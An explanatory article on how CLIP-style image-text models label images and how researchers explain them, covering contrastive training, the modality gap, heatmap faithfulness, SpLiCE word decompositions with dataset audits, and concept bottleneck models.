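# Explaining CLIP-style image-text models: concepts, zero-shot labels and the faithfulness of explanations

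## How does a CLIP-style model label an image?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers. The other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length, and training makes the two lists similar when the text belongs to the image. The model can then sort photographs into categories it wasn't trained to predict. Someone writes down the category names, the text network turns each name into numbers, and the photograph gets the name whose numbers are closest to its own. Many later models use the same design and are also called "CLIP-style".

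Since pictures and words share one space, researchers can also try to describe in words the numbers that represent an image. Much of the research on explaining these models starts with this idea. Checking whether such a description is true of the model is harder than checking whether it reads well.

### Training on captions

Researchers call the list of numbers an embedding and the network that produces it an encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe the original model in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the web by looking for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries, taking up to 20,000 pairs per query. Their image encoders were either ResNets, which are convolutional networks, or vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and mix information across them. The text encoder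 was also a transformer. A final linear step in each encoder maps its output into the shared space, and the model then scales every embedding to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle.

Each training step takes N = 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine of every image with every text, which fills an N × N table with the true pairs on the diagonal. For image i, with image embedding vᵢ and text embeddings tⱼ, the loss is

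loss(i) = −log [ exp(s · cos(vᵢ, tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)) ]

where s is a scale that the model learns along with its other weights. (Papers usually write 1/τ for s and call τ the temperature.) A matching loss compares each text with all the images, and training minimises the average of the two. The loss drops when the cosine of a true pair rises. It also drops when the cosines of mismatched pairs fall, hence "contrastive".

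Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the words of the caption. A transformer trained on that task learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted the caption's words without their order. Replacing the simpler model's objective with the contrastive one made training a further four times more efficient. They also point out that each batch amounts to a new classification problem with 32,768 classes, each with one example and a caption instead of a class name. The trained model does the same task when it labels a photograph, but with fewer classes to choose from.

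### From cosines to a label

CLIP is a zero-shot classifier when it is used without further training or labelled examples of the task. *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026) describes the procedure. Each class name goes into a sentence such as "a photo of a {class}", and CLIP computes embeddings of these sentences and of the image. It then chooses the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding.

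Suppose the candidate labels for a photograph are "dog", "wolf" and "fox", and their cosines are 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22. CLIP multiplies these nearly equal values by its scale before turning them into probabilities. Radford and colleagues started the scale at about 14 and capped it at 100, and Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) note in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* that it ends up at the cap. The three scores therefore become 28, 25 and 22. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so we can subtract 28 from each score, which gives e⁰ = 1, e⁻³ ≈ 0.050 and e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025. These add up to about 1.052, and dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.95 for "dog", 0.05 for "wolf" and 0.002 for "fox".

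| Scale | dog (0.28) | wolf (0.25) | fox (0.22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 14.3 (start of training) | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 100 (end of training) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

At a scale of 100, every 0.01 of cosine multiplies the odds between two labels by e, about 2.7. A 95% probability therefore measures how well a label fits the picture relative to the other listed labels, and gives little information about how well it fits in absolute terms (a cosine of 0.28 is an angle of 74 degrees). Adding "husky" to the list, also at 0.28, lowers the probability of "dog" to 49% with no change in the photograph. This sensitivity also affects explanations. If covering part of the image lowers the "dog" cosine by 0.03 and leaves the others in the original list unchanged, the probability of "dog" drops by about half, though the image embedding may have moved very little.

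There is a second way to see this calculation, and most concept-based explanations depend on it. Write the class sentences' embeddings as the columns of a matrix W. The scores for an image embedding v are then vᵀW times the scale, as *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) spells out. That is an ordinary linear classifier, except that its weights come from text and nobody fitted them to labelled images. The margin of "dog" over "wolf" is

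100 · v · (t_dog − t_wolf)

which in the example equals 3. If someone can write v as a sum of parts, say one for fur and one for snow, the margin splits exactly into a contribution from each part. The catch is that only this last step is linear. Everything between the pixels and v is a deep network, and a tidy account of the last step leaves it unexplained.

The wording of the sentence matters because the sentence supplies the weights. "Crane" could be a bird or a machine, and ImageNet contains both. "Boxer" could be a dog or an athlete. Web captions are also rarely a single word. Radford and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points by using "A photo of a {label}." and by another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 templates, which still gives one weight vector per class. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled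 photographs. The CLIP model was poor at counting objects, classifying satellite images and detecting tumours in tissue.

### Adding labelled images

When a task has labelled images, there are several ways to use them, which differ in how much of CLIP they change.

| | What training changes | Loss | Can it take new class names afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classifier | Nothing | None | Yes |
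| Linear probe | An added layer only; the encoder stays frozen | Classification | No, the layer has fixed classes |
| Full fine-tuning | The image encoder and an added layer | Classification | Not reliably |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | Both encoders and the temperature | CLIP's own | Yes, with doubts about unfamiliar wording |

A linear probe has the same form as the zero-shot classifier and uses the same image embedding v, but its W is learned from labelled images instead of derived from text. In the 2021 paper, zero-shot CLIP on average matched a probe trained on four labelled images per class, and on ImageNet it matched one trained on sixteen per class. With the whole training set, the probe beat the zero-shot classifier by 10 to 25 points on most datasets. The image embeddings evidently contain information about the classes that the text-derived weights don't capture.

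Full fine-tuning changes the image embedding v. In the usual version, described in *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022), the added layer starts from the zero-shot weights. Training then updates that layer and the image encoder on labelled images with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. This training doesn't use the text encoder, so nothing keeps the new image embeddings aligned with sentences outside the class list. *StarFT* (2025) therefore describes the fine-tuned model as unsuitable for open-vocabulary tasks, where users supply their own labels.

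*Finetune like you pretrain* addresses this by turning each label back into a caption and keeping the original contrastive loss, so the model still accepts text. According to *StarFT*, this may not preserve all of CLIP's matching ability, especially for wording unlike the templates used in fine-tuning. *StarFT* also tracked accuracy on subgroups of images during fine-tuning on ImageNet, and found that even recent methods designed for robustness struggle to avoid spurious correlations, which are cues, such as a typical background, that accompany a class without being part of it. Weight ensembling, a milder option, takes a weighted average of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models' weights, but the resulting image encoder still differs from the original.

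### Which models people use in 2026

LLaVA-1.5, an open language model that accepts images, uses OpenAI's own CLIP encoder, while the related LLaVA-Video uses a successor, SigLIP, according to *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026). Much current research builds on SigLIP 2 from Google DeepMind. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) keep the two encoders but replace the softmax in training with a sigmoid. Each image-text combination in the batch is then scored separately as a match or non-match, so scores for different labels need not sum to one. They trained on 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages, and added a captioning task and losses that improve the features of individual patches. Their ViT-B/16 model reaches 78.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.3% for CLIP's model of the same type and resolution, and their largest model reaches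 85.0%.

*TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer family of models, also developed at Google DeepMind, that addresses a weakness that matters for explanation. A model can match whole images to text well but match single patches badly. In the previous TIPS generation, the largest model scored 11.4 on a test of outlining named objects, while a smaller model it had helped to train scored 33.5. TIPSv2 changes the training loss to cover visible patches as well as masked ones.

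Besides labelling, these models have two main uses, one of which is search. *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses SigLIP for image retrieval. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) reports that, on the Flickr30K benchmark, SigLIP 2 ranks the right image first for 85.3% of captions, compared with 72.5% for the largest of the paper's own caption-generating models and 66.9% for CLIP.

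A CLIP-style image encoder can also supply the visual input to a multimodal language model. Accuracy alone is not enough to choose an encoder for this. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, paired 70 encoders with three small language models and found that the encoders' linear-probe scores correlated only moderately (0.48 to 0.59) with the performance of the combined systems.

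CLIP-style encoders are common in 2026, but some developers now drop the encoder and feed patches of pixels straight into the language model. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) measured the effect in small models. With a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, access to the image raised accuracy on digits in answers about documents from 62% to 90%. Without the encoder, access to the image added 2 to 3 points. But production models with no encoder, such as Gemma 4 12B, do learn to use page layout, to a degree that overlaps with recent encoder-based models.

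### Concepts and the modality gap

An embedding is "dense", meaning that almost all of its several hundred numbers are non-zero, and none of them is named. The training objective doesn't assign a concept such as "feathers" to its own coordinate, because the loss stays the same when any rotation R is applied to every image embedding v and text embedding t. The rotation changes the coordinates, but (Rv) · (Rt) = v · t, so all cosines and predictions stay the same too.

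In this literature, a concept is a property or thing that a person can name, represented as a direction in the embedding space. The easy way to find that direction is to put the word through the text encoder. *TextCAM* (2025), for instance, uses CLIP's text embeddings of red, blue, yellow, cube, ball and cylinder as concepts for pictures of simple solids.

Borrowing directions from text is a problem because CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions of the shared space. *Mind the Gap* (2022) first described this separation, called the modality gap. Researchers usually measure it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, a measure that *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) applies to CLIP-style models. Even an image and a text that match well can be far apart. At a cosine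 of 0.28, the photograph and its label are 1.2 units apart on a sphere whose diameter is 2.

*Mind the Gap* traced the gap between image and text embeddings to the start of training. Untrained encoders already place their outputs in narrow, separate cones, and the contrastive loss preserves the distance between them. Later experiments suggest that the loss itself plays a larger role. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) found that a gap emerges even when training starts without one, and that only a few coordinates drive it. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim and Murphy (2024) found a gap even when both encoders received the same kind of data.

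Mager and colleagues gave two encoders identical starting weights and fed them differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits, so there was no gap at the start and no second modality to cause one. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings separated almost at once. They argue that the loss rewards distance between mismatched pairs, and that with two independent encoders, an easy way to get that distance is to move all of one encoder's outputs away from all of the other's. When they added mismatched pairs from within the same modality, separating the two sets was no longer enough, and the gap shrank. CLIP models fine-tuned this way, with both encoders updated, were also better at zero-shot classification than models fine-tuned with the standard loss. However, *Mind the Gap* had found that widening the gap can help on some tasks, so the gap's size alone is a poor guide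 to a model's quality.

Much of this offset does not affect labelling. Whatever all the class sentences have in common adds the same amount to every class's score, and the softmax cancels it. Methods that try to build an image embedding by adding up word embeddings need to correct for the offset first, because nothing cancels it there.

### Heatmaps and faithfulness

The other common explanation is an attribution map, a heatmap that scores how much each region of the image contributed to a prediction. Unlike concepts, a map doesn't name the property the classifier used. *TextCAM* gives an example with two classifiers on the same frozen encoder, one for shape and one for colour. Given a blue cube, both heatmaps highlight the cube, and only the words show that one classifier depends on its shape and the other on its colour.

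An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on, whether or not it looks sensible to people. It is easy to produce an unfaithful explanation of CLIP because, in its vision transformers, the image embedding comes from one extra token, and the last layer's outputs for the patches never enter the score. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore object to maps that compare patch features with the text, since such a map may find the dog using features that the prediction did not use. Their method follows the gradient of the matching score back into the network. They test maps by removing or inserting pixels in order of claimed importance and recording the change in score, which is the idea behind the deletion score.

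A heatmap can look plausible even when it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested an image classifier that predates CLIP on a photograph of a junco, a small bird. Guided Backpropagation, which traces gradients back to the pixels and discards the negative ones, produced a heatmap that outlined the bird. Adebayo and colleagues then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, until nothing it had learned was left, and the map still outlined the bird. The maps were strikingly similar to the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no training. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that weights a late layer's features by their gradients, did change when the weights did. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and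 still point to the wrong regions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeated the test on HiT, a transformer built for interpretability, and HiT's maps also changed substantially.

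## Can an image embedding be written as a short list of words?

To split the margin between two labels into named contributions, we first need to write the image embedding as a sum of named parts. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this without training anything. SpLiCE puts a long, fixed list of words and short phrases through CLIP's text encoder, then searches for a handful whose weighted embeddings add up to something close to the image embedding. For a photograph of a knife stabbing an orange with a sad face, the list starts with "vitamin c" (0.10), "oranges" (0.08), "fresh orange" (0.06), "depression" (0.04) and "unhappy" (0.04).

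### Building the dictionary

The words come from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of web images used to train many CLIP-style models. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out sexual and other unsafe captions, then took the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases. They also removed near-duplicates, so that no two entries had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and dropped any phrase whose embedding was that close to the average of its two words' embeddings.

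These words come from image captions and were not chosen for a particular task. Earlier methods often asked a language model to write a list of concepts for one dataset. When Bhalla and colleagues used such a list instead, accuracy and the match with the original embeddings both got clearly worse. The source of the captions seems to matter less. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, 10,000 words from the captions of MSCOCO (everyday photographs described by people) did almost exactly as well as 10,000 from LAION.

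The modality gap has to be dealt with first. Before any correction, MSCOCO images had an average cosine of about 0.3 with each other, and so did the captions, but the average between images and captions was close to zero. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding μ_img from the image embedding v, and the average dictionary embedding μ_con from each word's embedding tᵢ. It then rescales every result to length 1, an operation written here as σ:

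z = σ(v − μ_img),  cᵢ = σ(tᵢ − μ_con)

Subtracting μ_img could discard information about the picture, so Bhalla and colleagues checked by decomposing μ_img itself. They got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". These words fit web photographs in general rather than any particular subject, so the loss is probably small. After centring, the average cosine is zero within each modality and between them. That shows the common offset is gone, but a picture of feathers and the word "feathers" can still point in somewhat different directions.

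### Choosing the words

The main experiments use a ViT-B/32 model with 512-number embeddings, and 15,000 vectors can be combined in endless ways to approximate a point in 512 dimensions. What SpLiCE is really after is the shortest list whose sum has a cosine of at least 1 − ε with z, for some small ε. Finding it exactly would mean searching through combinations of words, so the method solves an easier problem instead:

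minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every weight wᵢ ≥ 0

The columns of C are the word vectors cᵢ, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights. The squared term measures how far the weighted sum of word vectors is from the image embedding. The other term penalizes the total weight, so words that help only a little get a weight of zero. Bhalla and colleagues set λ to leave 5 to 20 words per image, which required values of about 0.2 to 0.3 on most datasets.

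A toy case with three concept vectors at right angles to each other shows the effect of λ. The problem then splits into a separate one for each concept, minimising (wᵢ − oᵢ)² + 2λwᵢ, where oᵢ = cᵢ · z is the overlap between the concept and the image. Setting the derivative to zero gives wᵢ = oᵢ − λ, and if that is negative, the weight is 0. If the overlaps are 0.8 for "dog", 0.59 for "snow" and 0.1 for "ball", and λ = 0.2, the weights are 0.6, 0.39 and 0.

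The sum of the two remaining vectors is only 0.72 long, so SpLiCE adds the image mean back in and rescales the result, returning σ(Cw + μ_img) as the rebuilt embedding. In the toy case, the direction barely changes, since the cosine with z is still 0.99. But the proportions shift, as "dog" has 1.36 times the overlap of "snow" and 1.54 times its weight.

Real concept vectors are not orthogonal. A space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 vectors at right angles to each other, and this dictionary has 15,000, some with cosines close to 0.9. The rule for each weight becomes

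wᵢ = max(0, cᵢ · rᵢ − λ)

where rᵢ is what remains of z after subtracting the contributions of all the other words. Each weight now depends on the rest, so the solver has to go round repeatedly until they settle.

Suppose "dog" and "puppy" have a cosine of 0.8, and their overlaps with the image are 0.7 and 0.6. With λ = 0.2, "dog" gets a weight of 0.5. This already covers 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the overlap of "puppy", and the remaining 0.2 doesn't exceed λ, so "puppy" gets 0. If "dog" were not in the dictionary, "puppy" would get 0.4. A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the thing is missing from the image or from its embedding. Such coverage may be one reason the lists consist mostly of nouns on every dataset Bhalla and colleagues checked. They guess that a noun such as "lemon" already covers "yellow" and "fruit".

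Negative weights are forbidden because most concepts, such as "tiger", have no opposite, and CLIP doesn't put opposites in opposite directions anyway. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after, whereas vectors in opposite directions would have a cosine near −1. Putting "not" in front of a word hardly moves its embedding, with an average cosine of 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the rebuilt embeddings came slightly closer to the originals, but the chosen words were further from those in human captions. Many of the negative words named things that weren't in the picture.

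### When should such a sum exist?

Bhalla and colleagues list four conditions that together would guarantee a short, non-negative sum of concepts:

1. Each image or text contains only a few of all possible concepts.
2. CLIP's embedding depends on those concepts and on nothing else, such as the lighting, the camera's orientation or the choice between two synonyms.
3. The embedding is linear in the concepts, so that the embedding of a scene is the sum of the embeddings of its concepts, each multiplied by how prominent it is.
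4. The two encoders give the same embedding to an image and a text with the same concepts.

Linearity makes the image embedding a weighted sum of image-side concept vectors, and the sum has few terms because the image contains few concepts. Alignment then allows text-side vectors to replace the image-side ones. The proof in the appendix also needs a fifth assumption, that the text-side vector of a concept is the embedding of its word, which is doubtful for words with more than one meaning, like "crane".

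Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that the conditions hold exactly, and the modality gap already violates the alignment condition. They regard linearity as the most critical condition and ran a small test of it. They put one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right, then found the weighted sum of the two images' separate embeddings that was closest to the embedding of the combined picture. If CLIP averages the two embeddings, both weights should be 0.5. On three image datasets, the weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, and the cosine between the weighted sum and the real embedding was 0.75 or 0.76. For two captions joined end to end, the weights were 0.59 and 0.47 and the cosine was 0.88.

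This is decent evidence, but only for rough additivity. With a cosine of 0.76, the mixture accounts for 58% of the squared length of the combined embedding (0.76² ≈ 0.58). Some of this agreement is also unrelated to content. Three unrelated images with cosines of 0.3 between them, about the average before centring, would already give weights of 0.23 and a cosine of 0.37.

The check also covers only two pictures placed side by side, so it doesn't test whether properties are matched to the right objects. A sum of single words can't show that match, because "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" add up to the same vector whether the cube or the ball is red. Two-word phrases help if the dictionary contains a suitable one. For a photograph captioned "Adult with orange umbrella walks on bricked open area", SpLiCE's list has "red umbrella" at the top with 0.07 and "orange background" further down with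 0.01, so the colour orange is attached to the background instead of the umbrella.

### Good labels from a poor copy

The strangest result in the paper concerns the rebuilt embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues used them for zero-shot classification in place of the originals, and accuracy mostly survived:

| Dataset | Words per image | Accuracy with original embeddings | Accuracy with rebuilt embeddings |
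|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 20–35 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SUN397 | 20–35 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Caltech101 | 20–35 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| VOC 2007 | 20–35 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet | 512 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 | 0.750 | 0.768 |

The rebuilt embeddings are, however, poor copies of the originals. Bhalla and colleagues compared their words with 15,000 random directions and with dictionaries of the same size they fitted to MSCOCO embeddings. The words gave clearly higher zero-shot accuracy, but the embeddings rebuilt from them often had no higher cosine similarity to the originals than those rebuilt from random directions.

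These two results are compatible, because a label depends on only part of the embedding. For instance, an error at a right angle to t_dog − t_wolf doesn't affect the margin of "dog" over "wolf". The 100 class sentences of CIFAR-100 have at most 99 independent differences between them, so a rebuilt 512-dimensional embedding could be completely wrong in the other 413 dimensions without changing any image's label. The comparison also favours words somewhat, because the class names are texts, and a dictionary made from text should be good at representing the directions in which texts differ.

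Bhalla and colleagues interpret the result differently. They believe that CLIP embeddings contain both the meaning of the image and non-semantic "noise", which would violate the second of their conditions, and that SpLiCE keeps the meaning and drops the noise. A few of their results fit this. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 words raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 but did not change the cosine. With 512 words, the rebuilt embeddings did slightly better on CIFAR-100 than the originals, as they might if the missing part had only made classification harder.

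Other results in the same paper are hard to explain if the word dictionary missed only noise. ImageNet has many classes that one or two words can't describe well, such as the red-breasted merganser, a duck. Adding the class names to the dictionary raised ImageNet accuracy significantly, so the part that the original dictionary missed must have included differences between species, which are surely meaningful. In a search test on MSCOCO, the dictionary fitted to images was slightly better than the word dictionary at finding the right image for a caption once the sums had more than 30 terms. It apparently recovered something that captions describe and the word dictionary missed. The nine-point drop on VOC 2007 is also hard to explain as a loss of noise.

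It isn't always clear which properties of an image count as meaning and which as noise. The second condition treats lighting and camera orientation as non-semantic, but the list for the stabbed orange includes "macro shot" and the list for a foal on a beach includes "blackandwhite bw". Bhalla and colleagues take both as signs that CLIP encodes perspective, lighting and colour. Whether such a property ends up in the list or in the remainder may depend on whether LAION's captions have a common word for it.

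The penalty may also cause part of the mismatch, because it shrinks the weights. The weights in the example images are at most 0.10, so with λ around 0.2 the solver has removed more weight than it left. Rescaling the sum restores its length but not the proportions between words. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that this shrinkage matters in a dictionary learned from CLIP's second-to-last layer. Refitting the selected vectors' weights without the penalty at each training step raised the share of variation that the dictionary captured from 0.87 to 0.92, though these numbers don't carry over directly because the dictionary is different.

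A more direct test would be to subtract the rebuilt embedding from the original and train a probe on the remainder. If the probe could recognise objects or scenes, the remainder wouldn't be noise. The SpLiCE paper doesn't include this test. Some of the remainder may be noise, but the paper's experiments don't justify calling all of it non-semantic. This matters for explanations because a margin splits exactly into words only for the rebuilt embedding. For the original embedding, the margin also includes a contribution from the remainder, which isn't assigned to any word.

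### Tagging images and auditing datasets

The most immediate use of the lists is tagging, since SpLiCE needs no labelled examples or task-specific list of candidate tags. The tags can be odd. For a photograph of a cow statue under a sign, Bhalla and colleagues report weights of 0.06 for "wedding sign", 0.04 for "cow" and 0.04 for "sweets". They conclude that CLIP prioritises text in images over objects, though one photograph is weak evidence for that.

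Averaging the weights over many images gives a summary of a dataset. For the ImageNet class "curly-coated retriever", the top three concepts are "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", a fair description of a breed whose name isn't in the dictionary. For "monarch butterfly", the list includes "lilac flowers", and Bhalla and colleagues found purple flowers in nearly half of the validation images. A classifier trained on these images could learn to rely on the flowers.

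Some entries need interpretation. "Adult male" ranks third for both African elephants and monarch butterflies, presumably because people who caption wildlife photographs use the phrase. "Benefit", which ranks high for face powder, is a cosmetics brand that appears in the pictures. "Doll" ranks seventh for "kimono", although all the pictures show real people. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that this reflects a bias in CLIP or in its training captions.

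Their best-known audit concerns the classes "man" and "woman" in CIFAR-100. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for "woman", while the only items of clothing in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They then checked the images by hand and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class, about 12%, show women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. They found this pattern without using clothing labels or deciding beforehand what to look for.

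Two further checks compare the weights with known properties of the datasets. Stanford Cars contains photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012, and the weights of "convertible" and "yellow" generally rose and fell from year to year with the true shares of convertibles and yellow cars. In the Waterbirds dataset, the training images mostly show land birds on land and water birds on water, and "bamboo" had an average weight of 0.0196 for land birds and 0.0007 for water birds. In the more balanced validation images, the weights were 0.010 for land birds and 0.008 for water birds.

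These audits are probably the most convincing use of SpLiCE, because anyone can open the images and see whether the swimwear or the flowers are there. The word list only suggests what to look for, so it does little harm if it reproduces the embedding poorly. But looking at the images can't confirm a claim about the model. CLIP may not use swimwear when it chooses the label "woman", even if swimwear appears in the photographs and is represented in their embeddings.

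### What people thought of the lists

Bhalla and colleagues also ran a user study, modelled on one from an earlier paper about label-free concept bottleneck models (LF-CBM). These are classifiers that compute the class from concept scores and don't need images with labelled concepts. Participants saw 20 random, correctly classified ImageNet images. Each image came with two explanations, each listing the six most important concepts. One explanation was from SpLiCE and the other was from either LF-CBM or IP-OMP, a method that builds sparse sums from concepts chosen for the task. On a five-point scale from one method to the other, participants rated which explanation was more relevant to the image, more relevant to the prediction, and more informative.

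Participants significantly preferred SpLiCE to IP-OMP on all three questions (p < 0.01). They also preferred it to LF-CBM for relevance to the image and for informativeness, but the difference on relevance to the prediction wasn't significant. The paper doesn't give the number of participants.

The question about relevance to the prediction is the closest to faithfulness, but participants were least able to judge it. They could see the picture, the predicted class and the words, but not the model's computation. A list of sensible words would probably have scored well even if the model had used something else. Choosing only correct predictions makes this worse, because a description of the image is then easy to mistake for a reason for the label.

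### Fixed words or learned vectors

The alternative to a dictionary of words is to learn the vectors from the embeddings themselves. The usual tool in 2026 is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild embeddings from a few active units. The learned vectors can fit images better because they don't have to match anything in the text encoder, but they have no names. Someone has to look at the images that activate a vector and decide what they have in common. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) says SpLiCE avoids this limitation by using a fixed vocabulary. The paper applies SpLiCE to class embeddings before and after prompt learning, a kind of training that replaces the wording around a class name with learned vectors. The two sets of embeddings are easy to compare because they are described with the same vocabulary. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies SpLiCE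 to embeddings of geographic locations, also with a predefined list of concepts.

Learned dictionaries also change from one training run to the next. Choi and colleagues used seven methods to train dictionaries on CLIP ViT-B/16 and three other models, repeating each training three times with different random starting points. Of the 12,288 vectors in a standard sparse autoencoder's dictionary for CLIP, only about 4,000 reappeared in the other runs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. If two thirds of the concepts depend on the random seed, it is hard to argue that they all come from CLIP itself.

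Choi and colleagues propose a remedy that closely resembles SpLiCE. A sparse autoencoder computes the weights in a single pass through its encoder. Their method drops the encoder and, like SpLiCE, solves a penalised regression with non-negative weights for each image, but it also updates the dictionary between rounds. With this method, about 9,000 vectors reappeared across runs, and many were more specific than a common word. The standard autoencoder had one vector for beer-related objects in general, while the new method had separate vectors for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A dictionary of frequent words would be unlikely to make such distinctions.

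SpLiCE uses a fixed dictionary, so its lists are repeatable, but this isn't evidence that CLIP organises images by the 15,000 most common words and phrases on the web. In tests on artificial data with a known answer, Choi and colleagues found that learned dictionaries which agreed across runs also tended to be closer to that answer (a correlation of 0.90). This finding doesn't support SpLiCE's dictionary, which would be the same in every run whether or not it matched how CLIP organises images.

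Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, see less of a divide between named and learned concepts. Both kinds of method choose a set of directions and combine them using only non-negative weights, so the points they can reach form a cone. The methods differ in how they choose the cone. Rocchi and colleagues therefore tested whether a learned dictionary can rebuild concepts that people have labelled. They used three image models, none of them CLIP, and included an untrained dictionary of random vectors as a control.

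The random dictionary was better at rebuilding the labelled concepts. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, it covered 91% of the concept vectors' squared length, while the trained dictionary covered 1%. But the trained dictionary's activations were better at predicting which concepts were present, with an R² of 0.76 against 0.20 for the random one. SpLiCE's random directions had also given a close fit, as measured by cosine similarity. A close geometric fit is easy to get with enough vectors pointing in all directions, so it is poor evidence that the vectors mean anything. Rebuilding embeddings more closely is therefore not enough to show that a learned dictionary is better than a list of words.

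*Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparsity into CLIP's training. It makes the final layer much wider and sets negative values to zero, while keeping the contrastive loss. The resulting embedding is already sparse, so it doesn't need to be approximated afterwards. However, this method requires training a new model and can't explain an existing one.

All of these methods assume that a concept is a single direction. Choi and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that some concepts may instead follow a curve or fill a region of the embedding space. A dictionary could only approximate such a concept with several entries, whether the entries came from words or from training.

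## Can a model classify through named concepts and still recognise new classes?

SpLiCE describes an image embedding in words, but CLIP's own classifier doesn't use those words to choose a label. A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, computes the class from concept scores alone. It needs a weight for each concept in each class. If those weights are learned from labelled images, the model can only recognise the classes in those images, like a linear probe. Several methods since 2022 have tried to combine named concepts with CLIP's ability to accept any class name.

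### Descriptions and trained bottlenecks

An early attempt needed no training. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked the language model GPT-3 which visual features distinguish each class in a photograph. For a hen, these might include a beak and feathers. The score of class c for image x is then the average match between the image and the descriptions in the list D(c):

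s(c, x) = (1/|D(c)|) · Σ φ(d, x), summed over every d in D(c)

where φ is CLIP's similarity. The image gets the class with the highest average, and the scores of the single descriptions act as the explanation.

With a ViT-B/32 model, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 58.5% to 63.0%. It also works for things CLIP has never seen. Menon and Vondrick added photographs of the word game Wordle and the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal, both of which became famous after CLIP's training. A search with GPT-3's descriptions found all of them within the top ten results. A search by name found no Wordle pictures and only one of the ship, with its name legible on the hull.

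The explanations are less convincing. Outside that experiment, CLIP compares the image with "hen, which has a beak" rather than "a beak" alone. Menon and Vondrick include the class name because descriptions are relative (a mouse's long tail is shorter than an elephant's short one), but a high score for the whole phrase may come mostly from "hen". Like the 80 averaged templates of Radford and colleagues, the descriptions still give each class a single weight vector. Part of the gain could come from averaging more sentences, a possibility researchers have tested by replacing the descriptions with random words. GPT-3 also makes mistakes, such as describing a wasp for the class "Vespa", which in ImageNet is a scooter.

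Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a real bottleneck, the LF-CBM that Bhalla and colleagues later compared with SpLiCE. They also got their concepts from GPT-3, but deleted those too similar to a class name, because "hen" doesn't explain why an image was classified as a hen. The method uses CLIP instead of human annotators to train a new layer on top of an image network. This layer has one unit per concept, and each unit's activation learns to rise and fall with CLIP's similarity between the image and that concept. The method drops units that don't follow their concepts closely enough on held-out images. A final layer learns the classes from labelled images, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class so that people can read them.

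On ImageNet, this model used 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50 it was built on. Its final layer has a separate set of weights for each class, so adding a new class requires labelled images and more training.

In *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2024) also object that training a new final layer on CLIP's features replaces the rule by which CLIP chooses labels. The weights then show what the new classifier has learned, which may differ from what CLIP does. This matters a lot to someone who wants to understand CLIP, though not to someone who only wants a readable classifier.

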